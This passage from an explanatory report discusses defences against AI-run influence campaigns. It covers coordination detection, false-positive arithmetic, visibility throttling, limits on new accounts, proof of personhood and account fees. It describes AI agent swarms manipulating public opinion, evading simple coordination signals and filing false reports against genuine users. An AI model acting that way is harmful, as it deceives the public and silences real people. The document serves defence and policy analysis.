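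A fair test of removal against exposure changes would give two teams the same budget and randomly assign each a separate set of communities where a campaign is active. One team would find and remove the campaign's accounts, and the other would promote reliable sources or limit resharing. Researchers would need to measure the same outcomes in both sets, including what undecided people saw, what they believed some months later, and how many genuine users lost reach or accounts.

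### Defences suited to AI-run accounts

Judging accounts one at a time is less useful when they cost little to replace. Schroeder and colleagues recommend constantly monitoring for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. This doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true. But AI agents can easily avoid the simplest signs of coordination, such as posting identical links within seconds of each other.

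Even an accurate detector will flag many real users. Suppose campaigns run 1% of a platform's million accounts, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. It will flag 9,000 campaign accounts and 9,900 real users. If campaigns run only 0.1% of accounts, more than nine in ten flagged accounts will belong to real users. Looking for coordination instead of judging accounts one at a time may reduce random mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could affect whole groups at once, because a sudden protest movement also looks coordinated.

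The response to a flag should therefore depend on how certain the flag is. Truong and colleagues suggest reducing a suspicious post's visibility while moderators review it, which slows its spread without deleting it too early. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would let users label, hide or move down posts that probably come from a swarm. They warn that swarms could misuse such tools by filing false reports against genuine opponents.

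Imperfect detection is more useful if people need to hear from several sources before they adopt an idea. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment by Mønsted and colleagues in which Twitter bots spread hashtags. A threshold model explained people's adoption better than a model in which each exposure acted independently. If a user needs to hear from two campaign accounts and follows exactly two, a platform that finds and removes half of all campaign accounts at random will leave both in place a quarter of the time.

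Limiting the reach of new accounts would make fast detection even more effective. In the earlier example, a campaign created 20 accounts a day and each gained two followers a day. If new accounts couldn't gain followers for their first 30 days, any account removed within that time would have none.

| Average lifetime of an account | Total follows without the limit | Total follows with the limit |
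|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 100,000 | 55,000 |
| 25 days | 25,000 | 7,500 |

The limit cuts the campaign's audience by 45% if accounts last 50 days. If they last 25 days, it cuts the audience by 70%, because most accounts disappear before the limit ends. Operators could buy or hijack older accounts, or create accounts well in advance and leave them idle. Honest newcomers would also have to wait a month to be heard, which could matter a great deal to people witnessing a disaster or organising a strike.

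Proof of personhood checks that a real and distinct person is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who they are. It would restrict campaigns that depend on thousands of accounts, but would do much less against a small operation like the Kosovo group, which could probably have recruited real people to replace its six fake users. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic fees. At a dollar per account, the most prolific of the earlier examples would pay only $80 a day for its 80 accounts, which wouldn't stop a well-funded operator.

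The check creates serious problems for honest users. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that rules requiring real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They favour systems that let people post anonymously after verification, with repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts. A platform could also make verification optional and give unverified accounts less reach, but then people who can't safely prove who they are would have the least reach.
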